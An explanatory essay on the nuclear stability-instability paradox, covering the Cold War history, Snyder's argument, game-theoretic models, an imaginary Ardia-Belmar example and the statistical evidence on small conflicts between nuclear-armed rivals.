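# The Stability-Instability Paradox and the Displacement of Conflict to Lower Levels and Peripheries

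## What is the stability-instability paradox?

The stability-instability paradox is the claim that once two hostile states can destroy each other, they become less likely to fight an all-out war but more likely to fight small or indirect wars, because neither expects a small war to end in its own destruction. In the 1980s, for instance, the United States armed the guerrillas fighting the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and neither superpower attacked the other over it. The arms control analyst Michael Krepon describes the whole Cold War in these terms in *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia*. Washington and Moscow avoided both nuclear and conventional war with each other, and competed through crises and proxy wars, in which an outside power pursues its aims by arming, funding or directing a local party.

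Strategists still use the idea. *The U.S.-China Stability-Instability Paradox* (Hiim and Tunsjø 2025) uses it to compare the U.S.-China rivalry with the U.S.-Soviet one, and concludes that a limited conventional war is more likely in maritime East Asia today than a land war was in Cold War Europe.

### Deterrence between two rivals

Suppose two imaginary countries, Ardia and Belmar, share a border, and Belmar holds a valley that Ardia wants. International relations scholars would call Ardia a revisionist power, meaning one that wants to change the existing division of territory or influence, and Belmar a status quo power, meaning one that wants to keep it.

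Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening harm greater than the gain from it. If Ardia's leaders value the valley but expect Belmar to burn their capital in response, they won't invade. However terrible the threat, it works only if they believe Belmar would carry it out, and most of what follows depends on this condition.

Suppose each country now has a hundred nuclear missiles, and Belmar keeps all of its missiles in the open at four bases. Ardia could launch a first strike, an opening nuclear attack aimed mainly at the other side's nuclear forces. It could destroy all of Belmar's missiles in one morning with a fraction of its own and then dictate terms. Belmar's arsenal therefore gives it very little protection, even though it is as large as Ardia's. Belmar's leaders know this, so in a crisis they would be tempted to fire their missiles before Ardia could destroy them.

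If Belmar puts thirty of its missiles on submarines that Ardia cannot find, Ardia can no longer prevent retaliation by striking first, because those missiles will survive. Belmar now has a secure second-strike capability, meaning that its forces could absorb a surprise attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. Once Ardia has its own submarines, the two countries live in mutual vulnerability, and neither can escape destruction by attacking first.

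States have to build mutual vulnerability, and two nuclear-armed rivals may lack it for years. Many people in the 1950s assumed that it arrived as soon as both sides had the bomb, but Albert Wohlstetter (1958) disputed this in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. To deter an attack, he wrote, "means being able to strike back in spite of it". He listed six hurdles for a retaliating force, which must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive an order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the air defences and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. A journalist had suggested that ten bombers with ten hydrogen bombs would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter calculated that even if those bombers sat in strong shelters at ten separate sites, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack aimed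 at it.

Ardia and Belmar can fight at three levels: nuclear, where they would destroy each other; conventional, where their regular armies go to war; and sub-conventional, which includes proxies, raids, sabotage and cyber operations. Ardia's leaders still want the valley but have ruled out a nuclear attack. Marching ten divisions towards Belmar's capital would be nearly as dangerous, because a government facing total defeat has little to lose by using nuclear weapons. But Ardia could arm a separatist militia in the valley, or slip soldiers onto a ridge above it. Ardia's leaders doubt that Belmar would sacrifice its own cities over a ridge by responding with nuclear weapons, so Belmar must retake the ridge with ordinary soldiers or let it go. In its simplest form, the paradox is that the fear of nuclear war that discourages large attacks also makes small ones safer to attempt.

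The word "small" can be misleading here. Kapur (2005), in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, counts a conflict as limited if guerrillas or proxies fight it, or if regular armies fight without crossing official borders on a scale that could inflict catastrophic defeat. By that standard, the battle for the ridge could involve heavy artillery and thousands of deaths and still be limited. The label refers to the danger to the two states' survival, so it is a poor guide to how many people die.

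### Two meanings of stability

Strategic stability is a balance at the highest level in which neither side gains by striking first. Escalation risk is the chance that a conflict at a lower level grows into one at the highest. People easily confuse the two, but escalation risk can be high even when the strategic balance is stable. Ardia and Belmar both have their submarines, so neither has anything to gain from a first strike. But suppose each has also given its brigades near the valley short-range nuclear weapons, with permission to fire them if the enemy is about to overrun their position. A fight over the ridge could then turn nuclear within a day.

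Writers use "stability" to mean both mutual vulnerability and a low risk of escalation. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on the economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling, connects the term with mutual vulnerability, in which ideally neither side could eliminate the other's nuclear forces by attacking first. The essay also cites the analyst James Acton, who found that proponents of strategic stability had never agreed on one definition. Kapur defines stability as a low likelihood that a conventional war will escalate to the nuclear level, and holds that the word has had this meaning in the paradox from the start. He means the likelihood that decision-makers perceive, which can change over time.

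Much of the later disagreement comes from this double use. Kapur reviewed the literature on India and Pakistan and found that almost everyone invoked the paradox but disagreed about how it worked. Some, such as the political scientist Šumit Ganguly, attributed the small wars to fear of nuclear escalation. Others, such as the theorist Kenneth Waltz, gave the opposite explanation, that the rivals are free to fight at low levels because they cannot fight at high ones.

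In the valley, nuclear weapons have opposite effects under these explanations. Weapons near the ridge would discourage Ardia from attacking if it attacks only because it is confident that the fight will stay small, but would help it if it expects the fear of nuclear war to stop Belmar from hitting back hard. An analyst who blames "stability" for the fighting hasn't identified which explanation applies, and a policy that reduces fighting in one case could increase it in the other.

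In Europe, the United States relied on extended deterrence, a threat to retaliate for an attack on an ally or other third party. According to Kapur, the paradox first emerged in the mid-1950s as a flaw in that threat. The Soviet Union seemed to have the stronger conventional forces on the continent, and the United States was unlikely to risk the destruction of its own cities to save France or Germany. Washington responded by deliberately raising the risk of escalation. It stationed ground troops in Europe as a trip wire and deployed tactical nuclear weapons, so that Soviet leaders could not count on a conventional war staying conventional.

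### Liddell Hart and massive retaliation

People worried about the stability-instability paradox before it had a name. In Arms Control Wonk's *The Stability-Instability Paradox* (2010), Krepon recalls that lesser wars hardly figured in the first debates about the atomic bomb, when people asked whether international control was possible and, if not, how to prevent further use in battle. He could not say who coined the phrase, though most writers credit the idea to a 1965 essay by the American political scientist Glenn Snyder.

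The hydrogen bomb, vastly more powerful than the weapons of 1945, brought smaller wars into the debate. In 1954 the British military writer B. H. Liddell Hart wrote that, to the extent that the new bomb made full-scale war less likely, "it increases the possibility of limited war pursued by widespread local aggression." If hydrogen bombs did not make full-scale war less likely, his claim would imply nothing about limited war. He also wrote only of a possibility and did not predict that limited wars would multiply.

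American officials had worked out much of this in secret. In October 1953 the US National Security Council (1953) adopted a statement of basic security policy that described a future stage of "atomic plenty", when each superpower could inflict critical damage on the other and neither could prevent retaliation. The Council thought this could lead to a stalemate, with both sides reluctant to start a general war. It also thought growing Soviet atomic strength might weaken the American deterrent against "peripheral" aggression. Finally, it warned of a danger missing from Liddell Hart's sentence, which was that either side might misjudge how strongly the other would react and so turn a local conflict into a general war that neither wanted.

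The same statement nevertheless emphasized the capacity to inflict "massive retaliatory damage". Secretary of State John Foster Dulles (1954) explained the policy to the public that January in *The Evolution of Foreign Policy*, and it became known as massive retaliation. Dulles argued that an enemy rich in manpower would, if free to choose, pick the place and kind of war that suited it. To meet every such attack on the spot, the United States would have to be ready to fight anywhere from the Arctic to the tropics, and its security efforts already cost more than $50 billion a year, with a projected deficit of $11 billion for 1954. Householders lock their doors, he said, but they rely on a system of punishment to deter burglars rather than posting an armed guard in every home. The United States would likewise depend on its capacity "to retaliate, instantly, by means and at places of our choosing."

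Massive retaliation was an attempt to close the gap that the paradox describes. In the imaginary case, Belmar announces that it may destroy Ardia's capital if Ardia attacks the ridge. If Ardia's leaders believe this, the small war never starts. They might well believe it while only Belmar can deliver such a blow. Once Ardia has submarines of its own, Belmar would be committing suicide over a ridge if it carried out the threat, so the threat sounds like a bluff. Krepon gives this as the reason American governments soon qualified the doctrine and then shelved it. The National Security Council had foreseen the problem in the paper that set out the policy. It observed that as general war became more devastating for both sides, the threat of it "becomes less available as a sanction against local aggression."

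Liddell Hart called his remedy "graduated action". According to The Spectator's *Stage-Property Shields* (1955), he considered the hydrogen bomb too dangerous to use against minor aggression, and wanted Britain to organise its forces to meet a range of threats. Reid's *The Legacy of Liddell Hart* (2014) reports that by 1960 Liddell Hart thought nuclear weapons were losing their deterrent effect except against other nuclear weapons, and that he warned that large powers could exploit the stalemate "under camouflage" by sponsoring guerrilla wars. American doctrine moved in a similar direction, towards limited war and more flexible nuclear options.

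Liddell Hart, Dulles and the Council agreed on the danger, which shows that experienced people found the logic sound. But they were reasoning about what rivals would do, not reporting a measured rise in small wars.

### Downward and outward displacement

A sponsored guerrilla war can take place on a rival's own soil or in another country. Downward displacement occurs when rivals fight each other by less destructive means because the most destructive are too dangerous, as with Ardia's militia in the valley. Outward displacement occurs when rivals contest the periphery, meaning places and peoples that they do not protect as they protect their own territory. If Ardia and Belmar left the valley alone and each armed a faction in Cassa, a poor country across the sea, their rivalry would move both down and out. If they instead sent their regular fleets and armies to fight over Cassa's ports, it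 would still move out, but not as far down.

The paradox as first stated is about levels of violence. Liddell Hart contrasted limited war with full-scale war. In 1984 the political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted all-out nuclear war with "lower levels of violence", a formula that later writers often repeat. The Council also wrote about peripheral aggression, but NATO planners had the most trouble with the case of a Soviet attack on Western Europe, which the United States had promised to defend.

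The claim that deterrence shifts conflict from the valley to Cassa depends on further premises. Ardia and Belmar must each want something in Cassa, if only to keep the other out. They must expect a war there to carry less escalation risk than a war in the valley. Somebody in Cassa must be willing to take their weapons. Deterrence must also be part of the reason they meddle in Cassa, because if they would have done so without their submarines, it has not displaced the conflict.

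Krepon asserts that the two arsenals channelled superpower competition into "safer" pursuits. In his Arms Control Wonk essay, he also suggests that rivals with nuclear weapons can survive periods of severe tension, and that their chances are better if they have an unspoken agreement to avoid dangerous meddling close to each other's borders. Such an agreement would leave them to compete in third countries, which might explain why conflict moves to the periphery.

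The broad pattern of the Cold War fits this account but does not prove it. In 1992 Vijai Nair, an early Indian advocate of nuclear weapons whom Krepon quotes, pointed out that the nuclear-armed states of the West had fought no direct war with one another, while conflict was "the order of the day" in the non-nuclear Third World. Nair used the contrast to argue for acquiring the bomb, though a critic of the nuclear powers could also use it against them. Neither argument is conclusive, because the pattern would be the same if the wars in poorer countries had local causes.

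### What the evidence has to show

To test the paradox, researchers first have to find out whether small conflicts become more frequent. Suppose Ardia and Belmar fought one great war and four border clashes in the thirty years before they had submarines, and four border clashes but no great war in the thirty years after. Border clashes now make up all of their fighting, but they are no more frequent than before. Deterrence of great wars has held, but the paradox's prediction that small conflicts would increase has failed.

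Even if the clashes increase, deterrence may not be the cause. Ardia and Belmar may have built their missiles because they were already quarrelling, and a worsening quarrel could then explain both the arsenals and the clashes. Comparing them with equally hostile pairs of states that lack a secure second strike would help show whether deterrence is responsible. Records of what the leaders expected when they ordered an attack would also help, especially whether they counted on the nuclear stalemate to limit the response.

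A researcher who counts only the disputes between Ardia and Belmar could record decades of calm while both help sustain a civil war in Cassa, and the count would include none of Cassa's dead.

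## How does Snyder's argument work, and what could defeat it?

In his 1965 essay "The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror", Glenn Snyder described a nuclear balance on top of the conventional one and asked how each affected the other. He disagreed with some strategists of the 1950s, who thought that nuclear deterrence had made the old balance of power obsolete and that the size of armies would matter much less.

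### The argument in its NATO setting

Snyder was thinking of Europe, where NATO relied on the American nuclear threat to offset what it believed were the stronger armies of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. According to Kurita's reconstruction in *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, Snyder reasoned that once Soviet nuclear forces could survive an American attack, carrying out the threat would be suicidal, whether the United States fired at Soviet missiles or cities. American nuclear weapons could still deter a nuclear attack on the United States, but they would no longer give West Germany much protection from a conventional attack. The Warsaw Pact would therefore be freer to use its larger armies.

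Kurita adds that the two sides would then be close to where they would stand if neither had nuclear weapons. So when a Soviet invasion becomes "more likely" in the paradox, it becomes more likely than it was when only the United States could inflict a devastating nuclear blow. Nothing in these steps makes it more likely than it would have been in a world without nuclear weapons, because Moscow has lost a reason not to invade but has gained no new reason to invade.

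If neither side could disarm the other with a first strike, and both knew it, Snyder expected them to be "less inhibited about initiating conventional war, and about the limited use of nuclear weapons". His lower levels of violence therefore included a few nuclear explosions on a battlefield as well as conventional war.

Snyder was also more cautious than his reputation suggests. Michael Krepon, writing in Arms Control Wonk, found that Snyder had introduced the idea as a point "often made in the strategic literature," then added that "one could argue precisely the opposite." The opposite case is easy to make. If neither side fears a sudden first strike, a war between them can grow by stages, from a border clash to a tank battle to a nuclear weapon fired at the tanks. Leaders who can imagine this escalation have a reason to avoid the border clash.

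In an earlier book, *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), Snyder wrote that Soviet leaders probably believed they could get away with a range of minor ventures "despite the objective existence of some probability of retaliation." On this version, the paradox can operate even when retaliation is possible, as long as the attacker thinks retaliation for a minor venture is too unlikely to worry about.

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin noticed the same trade-off in a passage published the same year as Snyder's book, which Jervis quotes in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991). They reasoned that if fear of total war helps prevent local wars, an agreement that makes total war less likely may make local wars more likely. They thought this added risk of local war might be acceptable.

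The European case also depended on an estimate of the armies' relative strength. Jervis accepts for the sake of argument that the Soviet Union could have conquered the continent if nobody used nuclear weapons, but he notes that analysts strongly disputed this. If NATO could have stopped an invasion with conventional forces, the declining credibility of its nuclear threat would have mattered much less.

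### The argument as a game

Snyder makes his argument in words and doesn't specify how secure the nuclear forces must be before small wars become safe. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Kroenig and Trager, 2015) models the argument as a game between two states. Ardia, the imaginary country that wants its neighbour's valley, can be State 1, and Belmar can be State 2.

Ardia and Belmar are dividing something worth 1 in total. Ardia now holds a share q and Belmar holds the rest. Conventional war has a cost of c1 for Ardia and c2 for Belmar. These costs vary by chance, and both countries can observe them. Ardia decides first whether to start a conventional war, and if it does not, Belmar decides. If either starts one, both choose at the same moment whether to launch nuclear weapons. The winner of a purely conventional war takes everything, and Ardia would win with probability p,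 so such a war is worth p − c1 to Ardia on average.

The important quantity is b1, the probability that Ardia would win a nuclear war if it struck first. It is high if Ardia's first strike would destroy most of Belmar's arsenal and low if Belmar has a good second strike. A first strike is worth b1 − C(1 − b1) to Ardia, where C is the harm from nuclear war. C is multiplied by 1 − b1 because a better first strike leaves Belmar with less to fire back. The corresponding probability for Belmar is b2.

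When Ardia is the dissatisfied side, meaning that p is greater than q, a conventional war breaks out only if all of the following hold:

- Ardia prefers a conventional war to the status quo: p − c1 > q.
- Ardia prefers a conventional war to launching a first strike: p − c1 > b1 − C(1 − b1).
- Belmar also prefers a conventional war to launching a first strike: 1 − p − c2 > b2 − C(1 − b2).

Suppose Ardia fails the condition about its own first strike. Belmar knows that Ardia will launch as soon as fighting begins, and would rather launch at the same time than wait to be hit. A conventional war would therefore turn nuclear at once. Both countries prefer the status quo to nuclear war, so neither starts fighting.

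Suppose q is 0.4, p and b2 are both 0.6, nuclear war costs 10, and each side's cost of conventional war is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A first strike would then be worth −3.4 to Belmar, which is worse than even the costliest conventional war. Belmar is therefore never tempted to strike first, so whether a first strike happens depends only on Ardia.

| Ardia's chance of winning if it strikes first (b1) | Value of a first strike to Ardia | Ardia starts a conventional war if its cost is below | Probability of conventional war |
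|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −3.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.97 | 0.67 | no cost is low enough | 0 |

In the top row, a nuclear strike is too unattractive for Ardia to consider, so it starts a conventional war whenever the expected gain of 0.2 exceeds the cost. In the bottom row, Ardia would prefer a first strike even to a conventional war that cost it nothing. Belmar would expect the strike, so the conventional war never begins. Snyder's logic therefore holds in this game, because better protection for Belmar's missiles raises the probability of conventional war from 0 to 0.20.

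But the change happens within a very narrow range of b1. With these numbers, the probability of war stays at 0.20 until b1 reaches about 0.945, and it is zero once b1 passes about 0.964. If the loss from nuclear war is set at 100 instead of 10, the range shrinks to between about 0.994 and 0.996. Kroenig and Trager point out the flat stretch, which means that improving an arsenal that is already fairly safe should have no effect on small wars. The paradox applies to the step from almost disarmable to not quite disarmable, and two rivals may take that step only once.

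The peace at b1 = 0.97 also depends on the game's rule that nuclear weapons can be launched only after a conventional war has begun. This rules out a surprise nuclear attack in peacetime, which was Wohlstetter's main worry in 1958. Ardia would get 0.67 from a first strike that Belmar did not anticipate, compared with 0.4 from the status quo. Without the rule, the unstable balance that prevents conventional war in the bottom row might lead straight to nuclear war.

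Kroenig and Trager also assume that each side prefers striking first to striking simultaneously, and striking simultaneously to striking second. These preferences require b1 and b2 to add up to more than 1. Going first therefore always brings some advantage, and the model excludes the limiting case of a perfect stalemate, in which the order of firing makes no difference.

The game has another equilibrium, in which each side expects the other to launch as soon as any fighting starts, so nobody fights. Kroenig and Trager set it aside because nuclear-armed states have fought many low-level conflicts. That seems reasonable, but it means that the paradox requires both secure arsenals and leaders who expect each other to hold back from launching.

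Kroenig and Trager also name models in which the result can reverse. If each side is unsure of the other's resolve, a nuclear advantage may embolden the state that has it, so an unstable balance can bring more conflict of both kinds. The result can also reverse if nuclear war can start by chance and becomes more likely as the fighting gets worse. An unstable balance may then keep the conventionally stronger state from using its full strength, which makes war more attractive to the weaker one. This is close to the mechanism Kapur sees between Pakistan and India. Kroenig and Trager expect such cases to be exceptions, and they also report a statistical link between nuclear stability and disputes.

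### A risk that nobody fully controls

In the Kroenig-Trager game, nuclear war happens only when a government chooses it. Schelling and Jervis thought this was the wrong way to picture a war between nuclear powers. Jervis argued that the paradox would hold if the levels of violence were "hermetically sealed off from each other", but that most leaders realise nobody can be sure where fighting will end once it starts.

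Schelling called this kind of pressure "the threat that leaves something to chance". Ardia would not believe a threat to destroy its capital over a ridge, but Belmar can put pressure on Ardia just by sending soldiers to fight for the ridge. Once they are fighting, frightened officers, misread maps or false radar warnings could start a nuclear war that neither government wants. Belmar can rationally take that risk because the most likely outcome is a limited battle. Ardia can believe that Belmar will take it, and may decide that the ridge isn't worth the risk.

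In the worked example, even a small risk of accidental nuclear escalation makes war much less likely. When b1 = 0.6, the probability of war is 0.20 without this risk. If any conventional war has a 1 per cent chance of turning nuclear by accident, leaving Ardia with −10, the average value of a war to Ardia before conventional costs falls from 0.6 to 0.494. Ardia then attacks only if those costs are below 0.094, so the probability of war falls by more than half. At a 2 per cent chance of accident, the average value of a war is less than the 0.4 Ardia already has, so it never attacks.

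If the chance is only 0.1 per cent, however, the probability of war falls only from 0.20 to about 0.19. The objection is therefore strong for a large invasion, which would put many armies and weapons in motion for weeks, but weaker for a raid that leaders expect to be over in a day. Snyder's 1961 argument could still hold for minor ventures even if it fails for a conventional war in Europe.

Jervis's main example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba. Both governments managed the confrontation very carefully, but a local Soviet officer still shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane against Moscow's wishes. According to Jervis, this convinced President Kennedy that the situation was too dangerous to continue. The historian Arthur Schlesinger similarly attributed Kennedy's urgency to fear of human error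 rather than fear of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's intentions.

The Cuban crisis is good evidence that leaders fear losing control, but weaker evidence of how often control really fails. Jervis admits in the same article that there have been hardly any inadvertent wars, meaning wars that both sides wished they could undo as soon as the fighting had started. This need not weaken deterrence, because people can fear something that has never happened. But leaders may become less afraid as crises pass without disaster.

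Jervis argues that if decision-makers came to believe confrontations were quite safe, they would feel freer to provoke them. They might also have to take bolder steps in a crisis to frighten an opponent who had become used to caution. Too much stability could therefore make the world "safe for coercion and violence". This is Snyder's paradox, but Jervis doubts that arms control will ever produce that much stability, because large military organisations are too complex and human affairs too unpredictable for the danger to fall close to zero.

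### Competition in risk-taking

If a shared danger deters both sides, a government can try to raise that danger until the other side gives way. Schelling described crises between nuclear powers as competitions in risk-taking, which test nerve more than military strength. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram 2025) opens with a 1966 passage in which Schelling argues that a main consequence of limited war, and possibly a main purpose, is "to raise the risk of larger war". On this view, a NATO division in Germany would matter even if it could not stop the Soviet army, because a battle against it could escalate out of control.

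Schelling had applied the idea to a real crisis five years earlier. West Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, and NATO could not defend it with conventional forces. In a memo that Kennedy read in July 1961, Schelling advised against using nuclear weapons to win a battle for the city. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* recounts that he wanted the United States to choose its weapons and targets for the message they would send to Moscow, to be ready for a demonstration strike on Soviet territory, and to measure success "by how well we manage the level of risk."

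Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, saw that using nuclear weapons as a signal could lead to escalation. If the United States used three, the Soviets might use six, and the Americans would reply with twelve. Eventually one side would decide that signalling was pointless and that it was better to gain the advantage of a full first strike. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* adds that Soviet leaders might not have recognised a demonstration strike as a signal.

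Nitze objects to Schelling's remedy, though his objection supports Schelling's premise. If a limited nuclear exchange would probably get out of control, Soviet leaders had good reason to avoid fighting that might lead to one, but so did American leaders. A shared danger deters whichever side is less willing to accept it, and that may be the defender.

### When more force brings more risk

Traditional accounts of brinkmanship, the practice of creating a shared risk of disaster so that the other side backs down, treated resolve as decisive and almost ignored military strength. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, gives military strength a role by assuming that a state that brings more of it to a fight does better on the battlefield but makes nuclear escalation more likely.

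Ardia then has to decide whether to attack and with how much force. If ten divisions are only slightly more likely than one battalion to start a nuclear war, it will send the divisions. If the risk rises steeply with each division, it may send the battalion and settle for the ridge. Powell finds that a challenger also uses less force when the defender is likely to be more resolute.

In Powell's model, a steeper trade-off between power and risk makes conflict at high levels of violence less likely and conflict at lower levels more likely. Powell presents this as a formal version of the stability-instability paradox, but he also calls the steeper trade-off a *less* stable strategic balance. Snyder expected more fighting at lower levels when the strategic balance was more stable, so the two predictions seem to conflict.

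The difference comes partly from how each model defines a small war. The Kroenig-Trager game has only one size of conventional war, so Ardia must fight it or do nothing, and a credible danger of nuclear war makes it do nothing. In Powell's model, Ardia can make its attack smaller. The same increase in danger might therefore stop a tank invasion and encourage border raids. A government that makes its nuclear posture more threatening to prevent the invasion could face more raids, and a researcher who counts raids and invasions together might see no change.

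Another part of the difference concerns control over escalation. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) distinguishes four kinds of crisis, one of which is stability-instability, according to whether the sides have incentives to use nuclear weapons first and whether they can control escalation. Snyder's basic argument fits best where neither side is tempted to go first and both expect to keep the fighting limited. Schelling's and Powell's arguments become more useful as leaders think they have less control.

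Some attackers may be able to keep most of their coercive power while avoiding most of the risk of escalation. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a nuclear-armed state can coerce another in a crisis if, among other things, it has a conventional option that can succeed on the battlefield without crossing the escalation thresholds it wants to respect. Seizing a lightly defended island might qualify, but advancing on the enemy's capital would not. On this account, the number of small wars depends partly on geography and equipment, which determine whether such an option exists.

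### The defender can be deterred too

Belmar may care so little about the ridge that it gives way rather than risk escalation. In Schram's model of this problem, the defender first chooses how strong an army to have, measured by its chance p of winning a conventional war. The challenger then decides whether to seize the disputed asset, and the defender decides whether to fight for it. If they fight, the war ends in a victory for one side or in an accidental nuclear exchange. Evenly matched armies fight longer, which leaves more time for an accident.

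The defender needs an army strong enough to meet two conditions. It must itself be willing to fight if challenged, and the challenger must expect to lose by fighting. If both sides have the same values and costs, the conditions are:

- The defender will fight: p ≥ 1 − αv/(c + nN).
- The challenger would rather stay at home: p ≥ αv/(c + nN).

Here v is the value of the asset, c is the running cost of fighting, n is the rate at which accidents turn a war nuclear, N is the harm from a nuclear exchange, and α measures how quickly conventional wars end. The defender's army must reach the higher of the two thresholds to deter a challenge.

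Nuclear risk lowers the chance of victory a defender needs to deter a challenge over a more valuable asset, but raises it for a less valuable one. Let α be 1 and c be 2, and compare a world without nuclear weapons with one in which nN is 0.4. For an asset worth 1.4, the required chance falls from 70 to 58 per cent, because nuclear risk makes an eager challenger less willing to fight. For an asset worth 0.8, it rises from 60 to 67 per cent, because the defender was already reluctant and now needs better odds before it will fight.

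If the defender won't pay for the larger army, the challenger can take the low-value asset without a war. Schram therefore finds that more nuclear risk always means fewer wars but sometimes means more successful seizures. He suggests that both superpowers valued West Germany highly, and that many disputes in Latin America, Africa and Asia were over assets they valued less. The same danger of escalation that Schelling described would then have protected Europe well and other regions badly, though this follows from Schram's assumptions and is not a finding about particular crises.

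Schram also disputes that nuclear danger always encourages restraint on the battlefield. If the danger comes mainly from a long war, a state may use overwhelming force to finish quickly. His example is Hungary in 1956, where the Soviet Union used 30,000 troops to defeat a revolution in eight days. He treats the Soviet Union as the defender and the West as a challenger that might have helped the rebels. The case fits his model, but Soviet leaders would probably have wanted a quick victory in Budapest even if they had seen no danger of nuclear war.

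### Western responses

Western strategists who accepted some version of Snyder's problem disagreed about what to do. The political scientist Charles Glaser sorted them into three schools, which he called punitive retaliation, military denial and damage limitation. They disagreed largely about whether mutual vulnerability left the United States with a believable threat.

The punitive retaliation school held that the United States needed only the ability to destroy Soviet society after absorbing an attack, because the possibility that a war in Europe would escalate would deter the Soviet Union from starting one. Jervis takes a similar position. He argues that secure Soviet forces need not leave America's allies dangerously exposed, and that the United States can protect those allies without an effective capacity to destroy Soviet missiles.

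The military denial school doubted that Moscow would believe a threat to destroy cities in response to a limited attack. It wanted limited options, including nuclear ones, that would deny the Soviet Union its military objectives. Jervis objects that this can make security zero-sum, because if each side believes it must be superior at every level of fighting to be safe, only one can be. Kurita describes a similar spiral among today's nuclear rivals, which fear small wars and respond by acquiring more options for limited force. Some of those options raise the risk of nuclear use, and others undermine the strategic stability that gave rise to the fear.

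Supporters of damage limitation wanted to escape mutual vulnerability by giving the United States the ability to destroy enough Soviet weapons, on the ground or in flight, to survive a nuclear war. A president with that ability could credibly threaten to start one. The strategist Colin Gray, whom Jervis quotes, argued that the United States "cannot afford" a balance so stable that it rules out an American first strike.

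In the worked example, the schools recommend changing different numbers. Belmar can rely on the 1 or 2 per cent chance of an accident, as the punitive retaliation school advises. It can instead strengthen its army until Ardia's chance of victory falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The probability of war then drops to zero at every value of b1, because Ardia would win no more from a war, on average, than it already holds. Or Belmar can improve its own first strike, as the damage limitation school advises. It would have to raise b2 from 0.6 to about 0.945 to eliminate the war this way, and Ardia would presumably respond by hiding more of its missiles.

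Kroenig and Trager's model shows most clearly what a state might gain from nuclear instability, but they do not recommend pursuing it. They think the United States should put preventing nuclear war first, maintain strategic stability with the other major powers, and deal with smaller conflicts in other ways, such as by strengthening its conventional forces.

### Optimum instability

Some American analysts have looked for a middle course. Rovner (2020), in *Give Instability a Chance?*, traces the notion of "optimum instability" to an obscure report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, near the end of the Cold War. The idea is to make an adversary's leaders believe that their own nuclear forces are slightly insecure, so that they are worried enough to avoid conventional aggression but not enough to fire first. Rovner argues that this logic had shaped American nuclear targeting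 since at least the 1970s, before the term existed, and was still visible in the Trump administration's nuclear policy in 2020.

Its supporters hope for other benefits besides caution in a crisis. An adversary that doubted its second-strike capability might spend money on protecting missiles instead of on offensive forces. Allies might find American promises more believable and feel less need for nuclear weapons of their own.

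Rovner doubts that anyone can find the right amount, because a government would have to create a precise degree of uncertainty in foreign leaders and then read their perceptions accurately as events unfolded. The worked example suggests that the margin might be narrow. Ardia's behaviour does not change until b1 reaches about 0.945, and at 0.964 the conventional war has disappeared. No intelligence service could measure an opponent's confidence that finely. The game also excludes surprise attacks and accidents, which are the main dangers of overshooting.

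He also sees a contradiction in the strategy's aims. It relies on rational leaders who will respond to danger with caution, but it is also meant to set their officials and military services against one another, which could make the government as a whole less rational. Over several years, military planners might react as intended to a change in the balance of forces, while political leaders in a crisis might react to their beliefs about American intentions.

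The idea still has advocates. In January 2026 the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, published results from a simulated war between the United States and China. In one scenario it found a wide band of "optimal instability", in which American non-strategic nuclear weapons (those for use in a regional war) deterred China without provoking catastrophic escalation. The United States won 35 per cent of the runs, and another 31 per cent ended in negotiation.

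Such results depend heavily on how the designers assume Chinese leaders would respond to a nuclear threat, and Schelling and Nitze disagreed about this same question over Berlin. A wide safe band in a simulation is therefore weak evidence of a wide one in reality.

Rovner concludes that deliberate instability could succeed only in rare circumstances. Leaders who fear enemies at home might escalate instead of backing down, and an adversary with large, dispersed and well-protected nuclear forces would be a poor target for the strategy. Snyder meant to explain small wars between rivals with forces like these.

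## Do nuclear-armed rivals fight more small conflicts?

Researchers have studied this question using two different comparisons, and people often cite the results of one as evidence about the other. Some studies compare pairs of nuclear-armed states with pairs in which at most one state has nuclear weapons. Others compare only nuclear-armed pairs, contrasting those in which both sides have secure forces with those in which one state might be able to disarm the other.

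The only direct test of Snyder's argument compares nuclear rivals whose arsenals could both survive a first strike with pairs in which one side could disarm the other. If Ardia and Belmar clash more often than two countries without nuclear weapons, the reason may be that they are larger or more hostile to each other. Snyder's argument implies that they will clash more often once both have missiles on submarines than they did when one could still disarm the other.

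Both kinds of study analyze pairs of states, called dyads, and count observations in dyad-years (one pair observed for one year). They usually measure conflict using militarized interstate disputes, a dataset category that covers threats, displays and uses of force between states, up to war.

### Pairs with and without nuclear weapons

In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, Rauchhaus (2009) compared conflict between pairs of states worldwide when both, one or neither had nuclear weapons. Disputes and wars were more likely when only one state had them. When both did, war was much less likely but low-level disputes were more likely, which seems to fit the paradox.

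Two nuclear-armed states were estimated to be about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war, but no historical record could support a figure that large. Data for 1954 to 2010 contain only 1,115 dyad-years in which both states had nuclear weapons. Even if such pairs would otherwise have gone to war every year, a reduction of that size would leave one war in 2.7 million dyad-years.

The political scientists Bell and Miller (2013) re-ran the analysis in *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation shows the critical necessity of reviewing accepted scientific results* and traced the problem to a computational error, which had inflated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million. Their full article, *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), used different statistical methods and accounted for how much each pair had fought in the past, to avoid blaming nuclear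 weapons for rivalries that predated them.

With these changes, both of Rauchhaus's results for nuclear-armed pairs disappeared. Such pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars (chance could easily explain any difference), and they were neither more nor less belligerent at low levels. There are so few nuclear-armed pairs to study that a real effect of moderate size could go undetected, so the result removes a piece of evidence for the paradox but does not show that the paradox is false.

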